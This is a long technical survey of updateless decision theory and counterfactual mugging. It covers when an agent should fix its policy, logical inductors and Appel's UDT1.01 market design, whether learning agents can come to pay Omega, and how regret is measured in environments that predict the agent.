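Suppose n is 1,000,000, and an inductor needs 500 steps to work out the digit of pi on which Omega based its offer. If f(n) = log₂ n, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps. Odd and even still look equally likely, so it pays. If f(n) = √n, the agent chooses after 1,000 steps. By then it knows that the digit is even, so it refuses.

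The agent that pays has had only 20 steps to learn everything else. Suppose an inductor needs 100 steps to learn that predictors like Omega keep their promises. An agent that uses the square root knows this from problem 10,000 onwards, but one that uses the logarithm knows it only from problem 2¹⁰⁰ onwards. Until then, the agent that uses the logarithm may refuse Omega, pay a fraud with a similar story, or choose badly in problems that involve no predictor.

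For this coin, the agent should choose its policy after step 100 and before step 500. If f is the square root of the problem number, that happens only between problem 10,000 and problem 250,000. If computing the digit took 50 steps instead of 500, the agent would know the digit before it knew anything useful about Omega, and no choice of f would help.

Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He would be surprised if there were a principled way to choose f, but he expects that something formal can be said about the choice.

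### No line between too early and too late

Whether committing early is a gamble depends on the problem. *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) distinguishes two cases. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that commits to taking one box ends up richer in the same situation in which it chooses, so the commitment looks good however the probabilities shift. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes is real, and whether the commitment is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior. If a mathematical fact replaces the coin flip, it isn't clear what the real prior is.

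The discussion of that post gives the example of a mugging over whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so an agent that knows only the length expects to lose about $56 by being willing to pay. If it sees that the number is odd, the chance doubles and the expected loss falls to about $12. If it then adds up the digits and the sum isn't a multiple of 3, the chance rises to about 1.3%, and a policy of paying is worth about $32. Then it divides the number by 7, finds no remainder, and knows that the number isn't prime. Each step takes a few seconds, and none is an obvious place to stop.

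The agent may also be unable to tell that it has stopped in time. A commenter on the post modelled an agent that searches short proofs, facing a predictor that searches medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent. Only a long proof settles the coin. The agent pays, but only because it can prove what paying leads to and can't work out what refusing leads to. An agent too weak to settle the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to settle, so for all this agent knows, there is a medium-length proof that Omega will never ask. The predictor could then also prove "if Omega asks, the agent pays", which is true because its condition is false, and it would reward every agent, including those that refuse.

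A reply in the thread argued that an inductor doesn't need a proof that a particular kind of digit is hard to compute. It could guess this from experience or from the assumptions cryptographers make. The commenter thought this might be right. If so, the agent could spend a small fixed time choosing a successor program and then run it, though someone would still have to decide how much time to allow.

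### Letting an earlier self choose

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Demski's post, asked why the inductor's own prices couldn't settle the question. The prices at step f(f(n)) would determine how to use the prices at step f(n), which would determine how to use the prices at step n. If n is 1,000,000 and f is the logarithm, the prices at about step 4 would determine how the later prices are used.

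Demski replied that it seems better in principle to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that commits too early could hand control to entities we don't think exist, while one that commits too late could miss the chance to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse that reason as it does.

*Predictable Exploration* had already sketched a longer chain, in which an agent decides how to decide how to decide, and so on. It left open which stage is the earliest that one can safely trust with power. One argument in the discussion for starting early is that an early self can always put a decision off, but a late self can't go back and make it sooner.

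Martín Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski, tried designs with several levels and thinks they leave the trade-off unchanged. Each extra level gives more protection against learning the wrong thing but makes the first chooser sillier. To avoid the trade-off entirely, an agent would have to know in advance exactly which information to use, and it could know that only if it had already thought for a long time or had a lucky prior. Soto therefore agrees with Demski that we should study the human prior and our own circumstances rather than look for a theorem that covers every case.

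In the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, because it can learn something and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but the past self still has to decide beforehand whether later actions should depend on a piece of information. If they do, the agent can respond well to some situations, but other agents may exploit the dependence. Different priors give different answers about when to allow it.

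Another commenter would get rid of f by having the agent update on every computation and on no observation. Such an agent pays the mugger when a metal coin lands tails, but refuses when the coin is a digit of pi that it has computed. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so such agents wouldn't race to commit before thinking. The commenter accepts that the agent does badly against muggers who use logical coins, but such muggers seem rare. If the agent expected to meet one, it could commit in some other way, perhaps by building another agent.

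Soto raised two objections. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he doubted that there is a sharp boundary between what an agent computes and what it observes, though he was willing to assume for argument's sake that all the agents that matter would draw it in the same place. His bigger worry was that other agents might not give up the advantages of being updateless about mathematics. He would give them up if he were sure that everyone else would, but agents with different priors may make commitments before their beliefs converge. An agent that commits itself in some other way also has to do so before it has thought much, so the commitment may be a bad one.

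### A prior that knows no mathematics

All of this assumes that the agent has to choose the right moment to freeze its beliefs. It wouldn't have to if it could keep a permanent prior that was ignorant of mathematics, and a universal inductor looked like a candidate. This inductor, mentioned earlier, is given no proofs, so it is uncertain which mathematical theory it is dealing with. It assigns probabilities to infinite bit strings, and unlike an ordinary inductor's prices, these probabilities are coherent at every stage. If we pair each bit with a mathematical sentence and condition on the theorems of arithmetic, we get a logical inductor for arithmetic. An agent could then learn mathematics by conditioning, as a Bayesian learns empirical facts, and go back to the unconditioned prior whenever it needed its earlier ignorance.

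Inductors give more probability to strings with short descriptions, so they give the digits of pi, taken as one endless string, a nonzero probability from the start. Suppose that this probability is one in a million. As an inductor sees more digits, it rules out more rival strings, and the combined probability of the rivals that match so far but differ later shrinks towards zero. When that total has fallen to one in a hundred million, the true string is a hundred times as likely as all its remaining rivals together, and the inductor is at least 99% sure of every later digit, however distant. (Strictly, these are the probabilities that the inductor approaches as it runs forever, but one that has run for long enough comes close.) A logical coin requires uncertainty about what a calculation will return, and the inductor has almost none about these digits.

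*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with Demski, works out what such an agent does when Omega mugs it. Omega gives $2 if a distant digit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 had it been 0. If the digit is 1, the agent is almost certain of this, so it expects a policy of paying on 0 to cost next to nothing, and it collects the $2. If the digit is 0, the same policy would lose it $1, so it refuses. The agent therefore wins the $2 whenever it is available and never pays, which the write-up calls the best possible outcome.

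This works only if the agent keeps its knowledge inside Omega's imagined case. Nesov had suggested that Omega could edit the agent's program at the point where the result of the digit calculation enters. A universal inductor has no single such point. Its traders include every efficient program, so some compute pi by familiar methods, others by methods nobody has invented yet, in encrypted form, or while checking themselves for tampering. To make them all arrive at a false digit, Omega would have to falsify everything logically connected to that digit, then everything connected to those facts, and eventually all of mathematics.

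Omega could instead alter only the calculations it recognises. Imagine two inductors, A and B, in a world where the digit is 1. Most of the money in A belongs to traders whose methods Omega doesn't recognise, while most of the money in B belongs to traders whose methods it does recognise. When Omega simulates a world where the digit is 0, A still believes the digit is 1, realises it is in a simulation, and pays. B believes the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega therefore rewards A and not B, although they differ only in how they do arithmetic. The write-up concludes that the problem is unfair, and that logical updatelessness has more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

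It also gives a different answer to how long an agent should think. Suppose the mugging depends on a final bit that matches an earlier, fair bit 75% of the time, with the same payoffs of $2 and $1. An agent that always pays averages 50 cents. An agent that looks at the earlier bit and is willing to pay only if it is 1 averages 62.5 cents, as long as Omega keeps the earlier bit the same when it imagines the other outcome. If Omega instead imagines an earlier bit of 0 whenever it imagines a final bit of 0, the agent that looked never gets the reward and loses 12.5 cents on average.

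So the agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed, and only then choose a policy. The proof is the usual one that free information can't hurt, applied to policies instead of actions. It uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite carry over to inductors. The agent also needs to know what the predictor holds fixed, which may be as hard to find as a good f.

A similar point came up in the thread on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, where a commenter imagined Omega offering $100 if the second prime number had been 4 instead of 3. Whether a policy of paying is worthwhile depends on how Omega chose that statement. If Omega searches for complicated false statements, the agent should refuse even when it can't tell that they are false. If Omega picks true and false statements equally often, an agent choosing one policy for all the offers might pay even when the statement is obviously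 false.

### Thinking time in proportion to the question

Appel, writing as Diffractor, has proposed a rule that doesn't depend on the predictor. In UDT1.01, an agent sometimes defers to its past selves. A past self can't have prepared an answer to every question, so it has to work like an algorithm that takes a new question, computes briefly, and returns a probability. If its computing time were unlimited, it would compute the digit of pi and refuse to pay. Appel's rule therefore limits that time to an amount proportional to the length of the question.

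Suppose Omega asks for $10 if a digit of pi is even, and if it is odd gives $100 to an agent that would have paid. For the third digit, which is 4, the agent keeps its money because its past self already knew the digit. For the trillionth digit, suppose the past self gets one second to compute for each of the 13 digits in the number one trillion. It can't compute anything useful in 13 seconds, so odd and even look equally likely, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, and the agent pays. The agent also pays on digits that it memorises later, because the past self it consults didn't know them. Otherwise it would do worse at this problem as it became smarter.

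Omega could make the same offer with an easier sequence that has a 0 in every even position and a 1 in every odd one. If Omega asks for money because of the bit in position 206,892,346, the past self can tell from the last digit that the position is even, so the agent refuses. The rule lets an agent be ignorant of facts that are hard to work out, but not of facts that are obvious once someone asks about them.

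The rule also covers needlessly long questions. In unary notation, a number is a row of that many ones, so five is 11111. Asking for the billionth digit of pi in unary takes a billion ones, or about 32 years at one per second. The past self then has a similar amount of time to think, which is plenty for computing the digit, so the agent keeps its money.

Appel defends the rule by arguing that an agent needs time proportional to the length of a question just to take it in. Requiring a decision with less thought than that seems unfair, while allowing a hundred years of thought would defeat the purpose. He finds a constant multiple of that minimum time reasonable. For example, if it takes a day to understand a situation, the past self might have a week to consider it.

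The same rule helps a powerful agent deal with a weak one. A small agent might cooperate only with partners whose reasoning it can follow. If the large agent simulates the small one completely, it may predict that the small agent will defect, and so defect itself. If it instead decides using early, simple beliefs about game theory, the small agent can check that reasoning, and both can cooperate.

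Appel's rule partly separates two things that f(n) ties together, learning about predictors and working out the digit. A past self with long experience of predictors can still be limited to a few seconds of work on the particular digit. The separation is only partial because an inductor that has run for a long time will have come across many of the nearer digits.

### A market with floors

Ordinary logical inductors can't answer questions this way. A trader's bets can depend on any price, so every price can depend on every other, and the inductor has to compute all of its beliefs for a day at once. On day n, those beliefs cover only a roughly polynomial number of sentences in n, far fewer than the number of questions UDT1.01 may need answered.

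Appel first tried letting traders receive any sentence on any day and place orders for it, with computing time proportional to its length. This fails for two reasons. The market would have to find prices for infinitely many sentences that all depend on each other, which no program can do. It would also have to calculate a trader's total spending on those sentences to check that the trader can afford its bets.

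The solution is to limit which prices traders can see. A trader betting on sentences of length n may look only at the prices of sentences of length n or less, for that day and earlier days. To price the sentences of length 3 on day 2, the market therefore has to solve six finite problems, one for each length from 1 to 3 on each of the two days. It can ignore longer sentences until someone asks about one, and can then work out what its prices would have been.

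Budgets also work floor by floor. If a trader arrives on floor 1 with $8, it might spend $2 on bets, leave $1 there for tomorrow, and carry $5 to floor 2, where it can spend that $5 plus whatever it left there the day before. The market can check that the trader stays within its budget on a floor without looking at any higher floor. When the prover proves a sentence the trader holds shares in, the bank pays out on the ground floor the next day. A trader that wants to move money down to the ground floor can therefore buy shares in a long but obviously true sentence and wait for the bank to pay.

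Floors are only one way to do this. The answers are computable as long as the market divides the sentences into finite batches and each batch depends on finitely many others. Computing them is still slow, because the limit on thinking time applies to the traders and not to the market. The market has to price every sentence on the floors it passes, and the number of sentences grows exponentially with their length.

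Appel reports three problems he hasn't solved. The first concerns bets that keep beliefs consistent over time. If today's expected utility is lower than the market's expectation of tomorrow's estimate, a trader should be able to profit by buying now and selling later. But the sentence about tomorrow's estimate is longer, so a trader on the lower floor can't see its price. Merging the lowest floors allows such bets only up to some fixed length. Appel's argument that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow UDT1.01 relies on a bet that the floors rule out.

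Another problem is that UDT1.01 depends on the limited budget for influence that *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* describes, and a market doesn't enforce one. An inductor's prices can reach extremes with very little money behind them, so a trader could declare thousands of unlikely situations important at little risk. The agent might then follow terrible early beliefs forever. An auction would prevent this, because a bidder has to put down money for each claim and gets a refund only the next day, so the bidder would soon run out of money. Appel hasn't worked out how to build an auction into the design.

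The highest floors remain a problem. A trader that always carries its money upwards may never get it back, and the bank won't lend against money it can't see, so to be safe the trader has to leave some on each floor. If it leaves half each time, it has less than a millionth of its money by floor 20. Leaving less lets it climb further, but above some floor it will still have almost nothing to bet, and a more patient trader can set whatever prices it likes there.

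A trader could instead climb to an enormous height and buy an obviously true sentence with what it has left. It would then have to wait a very long time for the bank to find the proof, so it could correct distant prices only on very rare days. Appel is nearly certain that on day n the market can eventually do well at pricing sentences whose length is up to any fixed multiple of n. For a multiple of ten, that means sentences of up to 10,000 symbols on day 1,000. He thinks this probably extends to any polynomial in n, but beyond that, the further the good prices reach, the fewer the days on which they hold.

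Beliefs about much longer sentences will therefore be garbage, and Appel suspects that any method of extending early beliefs to everything later would meet the same obstacles. His remedy is to make sure that early selves expect the distant future to have very little influence on them. A much later agent can then ignore its earliest selves, which know nothing about its situation but also don't think it affects them, and consult a more recent one.

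## Whether an agent that learns can also pay in counterfactual mugging

An agent that chooses its policy early enough pays Omega because it still thinks heads is fairly likely. This doesn't mean an agent could learn to pay by trial and error. Garrabrant's game with a hidden bit, the second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows how an agent can learn the opposite from experience.

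Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 100 on a 1 if it is expected to take the 5 on a 0. The best policy is to take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1, which averages 57.5, compared with 10 for always taking the 10.

### Why the 10 always looks better

Unlike a predictor of equal power, this one foresees the agent's explorations. It lacks only the bit itself, which reaches it much later.

Suppose the agent couldn't see the bit either. Always taking the 5 would earn 5 plus half of 100, or 55 on average. The predictor would notice whenever the agent was about to explore taking the 5, so exploring would be profitable and the agent would learn to take the 5. An agent that sees the bit ends up with 10, despite having more information.

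To see why, consider a learner that compares the two actions separately for each bit, and explores the other action 1% of the time. Assume that whether it explores on a 0 has nothing to do with whether it explores on a 1. Its average rewards are then:

| What the agent usually does | 5 on a 0 | 10 on a 0 | 5 on a 1 | 10 on a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 10 on either bit | 5 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
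| Takes the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1 | 5 | 10 | 104 | 109 |

On a 0, the 10 gives 5 more reward in every comparison, so a learner that starts with the best policy abandons it. Its reward on a 1 then falls from 109 to 11. The learner can observe this drop but can't attribute it to any action, because it changed what it does on a 0 and the loss appears on a 1.

Garrabrant mainly worries that this agent would want to replace its own way of making decisions, which would also make its behavior hard to predict from its decision theory.

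The learner can find the best policy if it tries whole policies over many rounds. Each trial of the best policy earns 5 or 110 with equal probability. Over 20 trials, its average falls below the rival policy's 10 only if all 20 bits are 0, which has about a one-in-a-million chance. This works because every round has a new bit. Likewise, what an agent can learn in counterfactual mugging depends on how often Omega tosses a coin.

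### One coin, met once

In Nesov's original problem, the agent has no earlier rounds to learn from, and paying will never show it the $10,000.

In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy argued that the trouble comes from setting up such puzzles as if the agent already had a model of its situation, and asking only what it should do. A realistic agent has to learn its model, and a kind of model means little without a method for learning it. Kosoy contrasted three problems, each repeated many times.

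In Newcomb's problem, almost any reinforcement learner learns to take one box. XOR blackmail is harder, but a learner can solve it with hypotheses that leave part of the world open, as infra-Bayesian ones do. If termites cost $10,000, the hypothesis "termites come 1% of the time, whatever I do" guarantees an average loss of at most $100 if the agent refuses to pay. The rival hypothesis "if I pay, there are no termites" also fits everything the agent sees. But it leaves open whether the letter will arrive, and the agent can't pay without a letter, so it guarantees only a loss of at most $10,000. An agent that follows the best guarantee therefore learns to refuse.

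Kosoy could find no such hypothesis for counterfactual mugging. Omega responds to what the agent would have done had the coin landed differently, and her learner's hypotheses couldn't represent this. She also thought it was unclear how any agent could learn such a fact by observation.

Abram Demski makes a similar point in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). When people apply updateless decision theory to a puzzle, they give the agent a prior that matches the puzzle's description, as if the agent had just been created with it. In counterfactual mugging they have to add to the description, because Omega tells you that the coin landed tails but the prior has to give heads probability one half. People often also add a backstory, such as Omega having a long public record without errors. Demski thinks such backstories matter more than they seem to, because they explain how an agent could have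 come to believe in the offer.

An agent could form that belief from other people's dealings with Omega. But if it has neither its own experience nor anyone else's to learn from, its prior alone determines whether it pays.

### A fresh coin every round

If Omega tosses a new coin in each round, the agent will see heads about half the time, but a learner that compares actions after tails still learns to refuse, as in the hidden-bit game. Kosoy's remedy was to let the agent commit before the toss. Suppose that at the start of each round it can promise to pay on tails, and Omega can see the promise. A round with a promise brings $10,000 on heads and costs $100 on tails, and a round without one brings nothing. The learner now makes its choice before the reward arrives in the same round, so it can observe that promising earns $4,950 per round on average. An ordinary reinforcement learner could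 learn to promise within a few dozen rounds.

Demski objected that an agent that can bind itself may do so before it knows much, and then be stuck with a stupid promise forever. Kosoy answered that commitments have to expire after a finite time, which limits the agent's losses from a foolish promise to that period. Demski hoped for a version without an arbitrary time limit, and Kosoy thought the agent might choose the limit as it goes.

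Demski listed some ways to do that. The agent could set a date on which it will choose the time limit. It could also name an ordinal, a kind of number that continues counting past infinity, and replace it with a smaller one at every step. If it starts with the first infinite ordinal, its next choice has to be a finite number, such as 500, and the commitment then ends within 500 steps. Any such countdown ends eventually, but the agent doesn't have to say in advance when. Demski saw the same trade-off here as with f(n) in policy selection.

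Kosoy wasn't convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging, so she didn't claim that every such agent must be able to commit itself. An agent that expected such situations could build a descendant that makes commitments. By 2021 she was more optimistic, and told Filan that infra-Bayesianism basically solves the problem, since its agents keep track of what they would have earned in branches that didn't happen.

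### The same coin for ever

Repeating the problem doesn't help an agent learn to pay if every round depends on the same coin toss. In Demski's 2024 example, Omega asks you for $100 after a coin lands tails. A week later it asks again because of the same toss, and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for each week you would have paid on tails.

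An updateless agent's prior gives heads a probability of one half, so the agent values the hundredth payment exactly as much as the first. It pays every week, and after fifty years it has handed over $260,000. It can't have learned to pay from experience, because it only ever experiences losing money. Demski expects many people to feel that at some point they are wasting money on a world that doesn't exist, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

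Several readers did not share this intuition. One compared the example to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another calculated the cost of paying daily for fifty years, thought it a good bet, and worried only about the honesty of someone who doesn't mention future payments at the start. Demski conceded that the example mostly appeals to people who already have the intuition.

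His other example is harder to dismiss. Suppose your prior gave a 50% chance to ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards like agents that update on what they see, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. You know you are on Earth, and Omega has just asked you for $100. With Nesov's payoffs, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on Earth, so an updateless agent refuses if the lizards' reward exceeds $4,950. If the prior gives Lizard World only a 1% chance, the threshold rises to about $490,000, but the lizards could offer more than that too. Even decades of living on Earth wouldn't change the agent's decision, because it still uses its original prior.

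An agent that never updates may also refuse to pay because of a world that it knows it isn't in. Agents need a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior contains many nonsensical worlds like this one.

A reader objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since a Bayesian might avoid apples all its life in the hope that a god will reward it after death. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents. Evidence can lower an ordinary Bayesian's probability for the god, and a teacher can correct its estimates of what apples are worth, but neither changes the weight that Lizard World had in an updateless agent's prior. Another reader pointed out that there may be as many worlds that punish a given policy as worlds that reward it. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out.

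### Two ways to require learning

Demski proposes two conditions that would rule this out. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be its beliefs after updating on each new piece of information.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at time t, the agent makes the updateless choice according to P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit.

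Under Learning-UDT, the agent must eventually satisfy its original prior and all its later beliefs at once. It can do this when each round uses a fresh coin. For example, neither P₀ nor P₅₀ contains any information about the coin in week 100, so paying is the better policy under both if they represent the offer correctly. The agent can't do this when every round uses the same coin, because paying forever is better under P₀, while refusing is better under every belief that takes the toss into account.

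Eventual Learning is easier to meet. Suppose f(t) is half of t and Omega tosses a new coin each week. In week 100, the agent uses its beliefs from week 50, which include fifty weeks of experience with Omega but nothing about the latest coin. If that experience has taught the agent how Omega works, it pays. Now suppose Omega keeps using the coin from week 100. The agent keeps paying until week 200, then stops because it is now using its beliefs from week 100, which include the result of the toss. By then it has lost $10,000, and it would have gained $1,000,000 if the coin had landed heads.

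This agent also pays in spite of the lizards, once its older beliefs reflect that it lives on Earth. It has to learn in order to pay, but it has to learn slowly. If f(t) were t, which the definition allows, the agent would refuse every time. Demski says he has a slower rate in mind, because he wants the agent to learn to pay when the coins are independent. He offers Eventual Learning mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't endorse it as a rule that every rational agent must obey.

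Whether a fully updateless agent could satisfy Learning-UDT with a suitable prior is an open problem. The prior would have to be broad enough for the agent to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging, and also limit how much the agent's behaviour in one branch can matter in another. Demski compares this limit to the assumption that the world contains no traps, which learning theorists often make even though they know that real worlds contain some. He thinks Diffractor has made some progress on this, and UDT1.01 depends on such a limit.

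### When branches care about each other

An exchange with cousin_it under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* shows when a fixed prior allows learning. An agent doesn't know whether it should value rainbows or puppies, gives each a probability of one half, and will find out which before it acts. If it should value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If it should value puppies, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90, since they are harder to make. The plan "find out, then make the right one" is worth 95 on average, and "make rainbows regardless" is worth 50. The updateless agent chooses the first plan, so it acts as a learner would.

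Now suppose that each set of values gives equal weight to what happens in the other possible universe. Demski calls such values nosy neighbours. Making rainbows regardless now earns 200 if rainbows matter, because both universes contain them, and 0 if puppies matter, for an average of 100. Finding out first is still worth 95, because each set of values is satisfied in only one universe. So the agent makes rainbows whatever it discovers.

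The lizards are nosy neighbours too, since they care about what the agent does on Earth. Omega is also one, because its payment on heads depends on what happens on tails. An agent that ignored every connection between branches would be safe from the lizards but would also refuse to pay Omega. cousin_it found it hard to make sense of values like "I want paperclips, even in the world where I want staples". Demski replied that his argument only requires such values to appear in a broad prior, where they are hard to exclude, whether or not they make sense.

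One could also limit the ties instead of cutting them. Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that an updateless agent could treat its possible branches as parties to a bargain. In Demski's toy version, you have $500 and Omega will ask five times about the same coin. You choose how often to pay so as to maximise the product of your final wealth on heads and on tails, a standard rule for a fair bargain. Never paying gives 500 × 500 = 250,000. Paying twice gives the highest product, 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, and paying three times gives slightly less. Paying all five times leaves nothing on tails, so the product is 0.

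With larger sums, this rule makes you give up a little under half of your money and then stop. That may be closer to what people feel they owe Omega, but Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy. The branch where the coin lands tails gets nothing from the deal, so it isn't clear why it would bargain. A commenter argued that any compromise leaves the basic conflict in place, because an agent facing five identical muggings can pay in some and refuse in others but must still either update or not in each one. Demski agreed, and saw no conflict with his own claim, which was about the whole series.

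Another objection to compromise is that an agent that updates, even slowly, will sometimes wish it had committed earlier, so it has a reason to make itself updateless. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would not modify itself. An agent with a broad and foolish prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance, and one that understood the problem with the lizards would want to fix it. He also distinguishes a reason that is good according to the prior from a good reason. The two coincide in a puzzle only because whoever wrote the puzzle also supplied the prior.

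### Practising in thought

Kosoy and Demski agree that decision theory can't be separated from learning theory, but they disagree about what counts as practice. Kosoy has argued that if a property is provably impossible in learning theory, then no agent has it. On this view, it is sensible to ask for a guarantee about repeated play, such as a bound on regret, but not to ask that an agent learn to pay in a mugging that happens once and resembles nothing else.

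Demski objects that an agent shouldn't need to live through a puzzle many times to get it right. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through imaginary games. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) argues that any good reasoner does this. An agent predicts how a problem will turn out by looking at similar problems small enough to work through, including the same problem with less time to think. Those smaller cases come earlier in what he calls logical time, because the agent's decision depends on them. They serve as previous rounds, so two agents could play tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move, in a prisoner's dilemma they face only once.

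In the thread under Finnveden's post, the two used Newcomb's problem to test their views, assuming that the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking both boxes then gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 next time, so it is worthwhile only for an agent that cares more than a thousand times as much about this round as about the next. Kosoy thought that such an agent should take both boxes because that serves its goals. She prefers to study agents that care about the distant future, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn.

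Demski replied that the predictor might read the agent's code and be right in the first round. An agent that reliably took one box would then get more money immediately, even if it cared little about the future. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right. It might learn this by meeting many predictors, but then it would again be learning from repetition.

Demski suggested that the agent could spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems drawn at random, trying to do well in each one separately. It might notice that it does better in some of them if it decides early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described how her own kind of learner, which can run programs on a computer, could do something similar. The predictor can simulate this learner as long as the learner doesn't run a program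 that needs too much computation. Over many rounds, the learner can discover that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too. Kosoy has since written that the idea of logical time is more powerful than she first realised.

An agent that faces Omega over the trillionth digit of pi could practise on nearer digits, about half of which are odd. These work somewhat like repeated coin flips, even if the agent meets Omega only once. If the agent compares actions only in the cases with even digits, refusing always comes out $100 ahead. To find the $4,950 average gain from paying, it has to score each policy across odd and even digits together. Demski notes that agents built on logical inductors fail here. They learn from all the similar cases but count only the reward for the decision in front of them, and as a result do worse even on that decision.

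Another difficulty is choosing which cases the agent should practise on. Demski designed an agent that follows whichever strategy has done best on average so far. It can pay in counterfactual mugging, but whether it does depends on the list of past problems it is given. If more than 99% of the digits on the list are even, it learns to refuse. Demski would like the agent to find the relevant cases by itself.

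Even then, repetition doesn't guarantee a good result when the other player is also learning. The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that nearly any outcome can be stable in repeated play, including one where both players almost always defect. Demski presents logical time as an informal aid to intuition and has discouraged attempts to define it formally.

### What an agent loses by refusing

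If paying is this hard to learn, it matters how much an agent would lose by giving up on it. One argument for paying is that refusing is inconsistent over time. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* replied that an agent following sophisticated choice, a standard theory in philosophy, refuses and is still consistent. Such an agent works out what it will do at each later point and plans around it. It knows that it will refuse after tails, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan.

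Soto answered that he called an agent stable if it wouldn't benefit from being able to bind itself, and that a sophisticated agent would benefit. The commenter thought this came close to assuming the conclusion, since people disagree partly about whether an agent ought to have no use for commitments. Another participant put the question as whether an agent that could choose its own decision theory would choose the one it has. Before the toss, a sophisticated agent apparently wouldn't.

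Soto doesn't expect anyone to meet Omega, but he thinks that bargaining between agents who race to commit can have the same structure as counterfactual mugging. He doubts that being updateless helps much there. Following a correct prior is beneficial by definition, but in a complicated world the prior is likely to be wrong somewhere. Soto suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average, because they would be stuck with their early mistakes and fail to coordinate with agents that started from different priors.

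He doesn't think that greater intelligence necessarily solves this. A Go player who improves will beat humans more easily, but will find a copy of itself just as hard to beat. Smarter agents will find better ways to reach agreements, but also better ways to trick each other into accepting a smaller share.

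## What counts as success in environments that predict the agent

Whether an agent that refuses to pay Omega has done badly depends on what we compare it with. After tails, it is $100 better off than if it had paid. Over many rounds, each with a new coin flip, it is on average $4,950 a round worse off than an agent with a policy of paying. Learning theorists measure such shortfalls as regret, and two ways of calculating regret give different results when a predictor is involved.

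The first kind of regret, which Oesterheld and colleagues avoided, is how much more another choice would have earned with the predictions held fixed. The second is how much more the best policy would have earned if the predictor had responded to it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is always right. An agent that takes one box a thousand times has $1 million of the first kind of regret and none of the second. An agent that takes both boxes a thousand times has none of the first kind and $999 million of the second.

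The first count is standard for adversarial bandits, where an opponent can set the payoffs based on everything that has happened so far. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls it a relatively "modest" goal, which researchers adopt because no one can guarantee much against an unrestricted opponent. It is the wrong goal for an updateless agent, which chooses its policy based on how the predictor will respond to it.

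### Regret, learnability and traps

To define the second kind of regret exactly, let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. The value of a policy π in an environment e is

V(π, e) = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

which also lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0.999 cares mainly about the next thousand steps or so. Its regret is

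Regret(π, e) = max over π′ of V(π′, e) − V(π, e).

A class of environments is learnable if a single family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1.

The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* covers the main examples of learnable environments. Bandits, in which the chances of each result depend only on the current action, are always learnable, because the agent can usually take the action with the best average so far and try the others less and less often. Environments with finitely many hidden states are also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, because then it can undo its mistakes.

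If environments can contain traps, an agent may be unable to achieve low regret in all of them. The essay's example uses two environments. In the first, taking action A on the first step leads to Heaven, which gives the highest reward forever, and taking B leads to Hell, which gives the lowest. In the second, A leads to Hell and B to Heaven. A learner that takes A with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1, so its regret is at least one half in one of the environments, however long it has to learn.

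Giving the agent a prior doesn't help it learn. If it assigns the first environment a probability of 70%, its optimal action is A, with an expected reward of 0.7. But it learns nothing by taking A, and it earns 0 in the second environment. In a learnable class, by contrast, any agent that acts optimally under a prior that gives some weight to every environment will learn them all.

The environments that Diffractor complained of, each of which rewards only one policy for the agent's whole life, put an agent in the same position without any irreversible action. Suppose there are 100 of them, each giving a reward of 1 at every step for following a different policy and 0 for following any other. Even if the agent chooses its policy at random, its probabilities of choosing the 100 rewarded policies add up to at most 1, so in at least one environment its expected reward is at most 0.01 per step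 and its regret is at least 0.99 per step. Most of the puzzles avoid this problem only because the predictor predicts one round at a time, so the agent can try a different policy in the next round and see what happens.

### When the truth isn't on the list

If a class of environments is learnable, the guarantee of low regret covers only the environments in that class. In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the true environment belongs to the class, and an agent can perform very poorly when this assumption is false.

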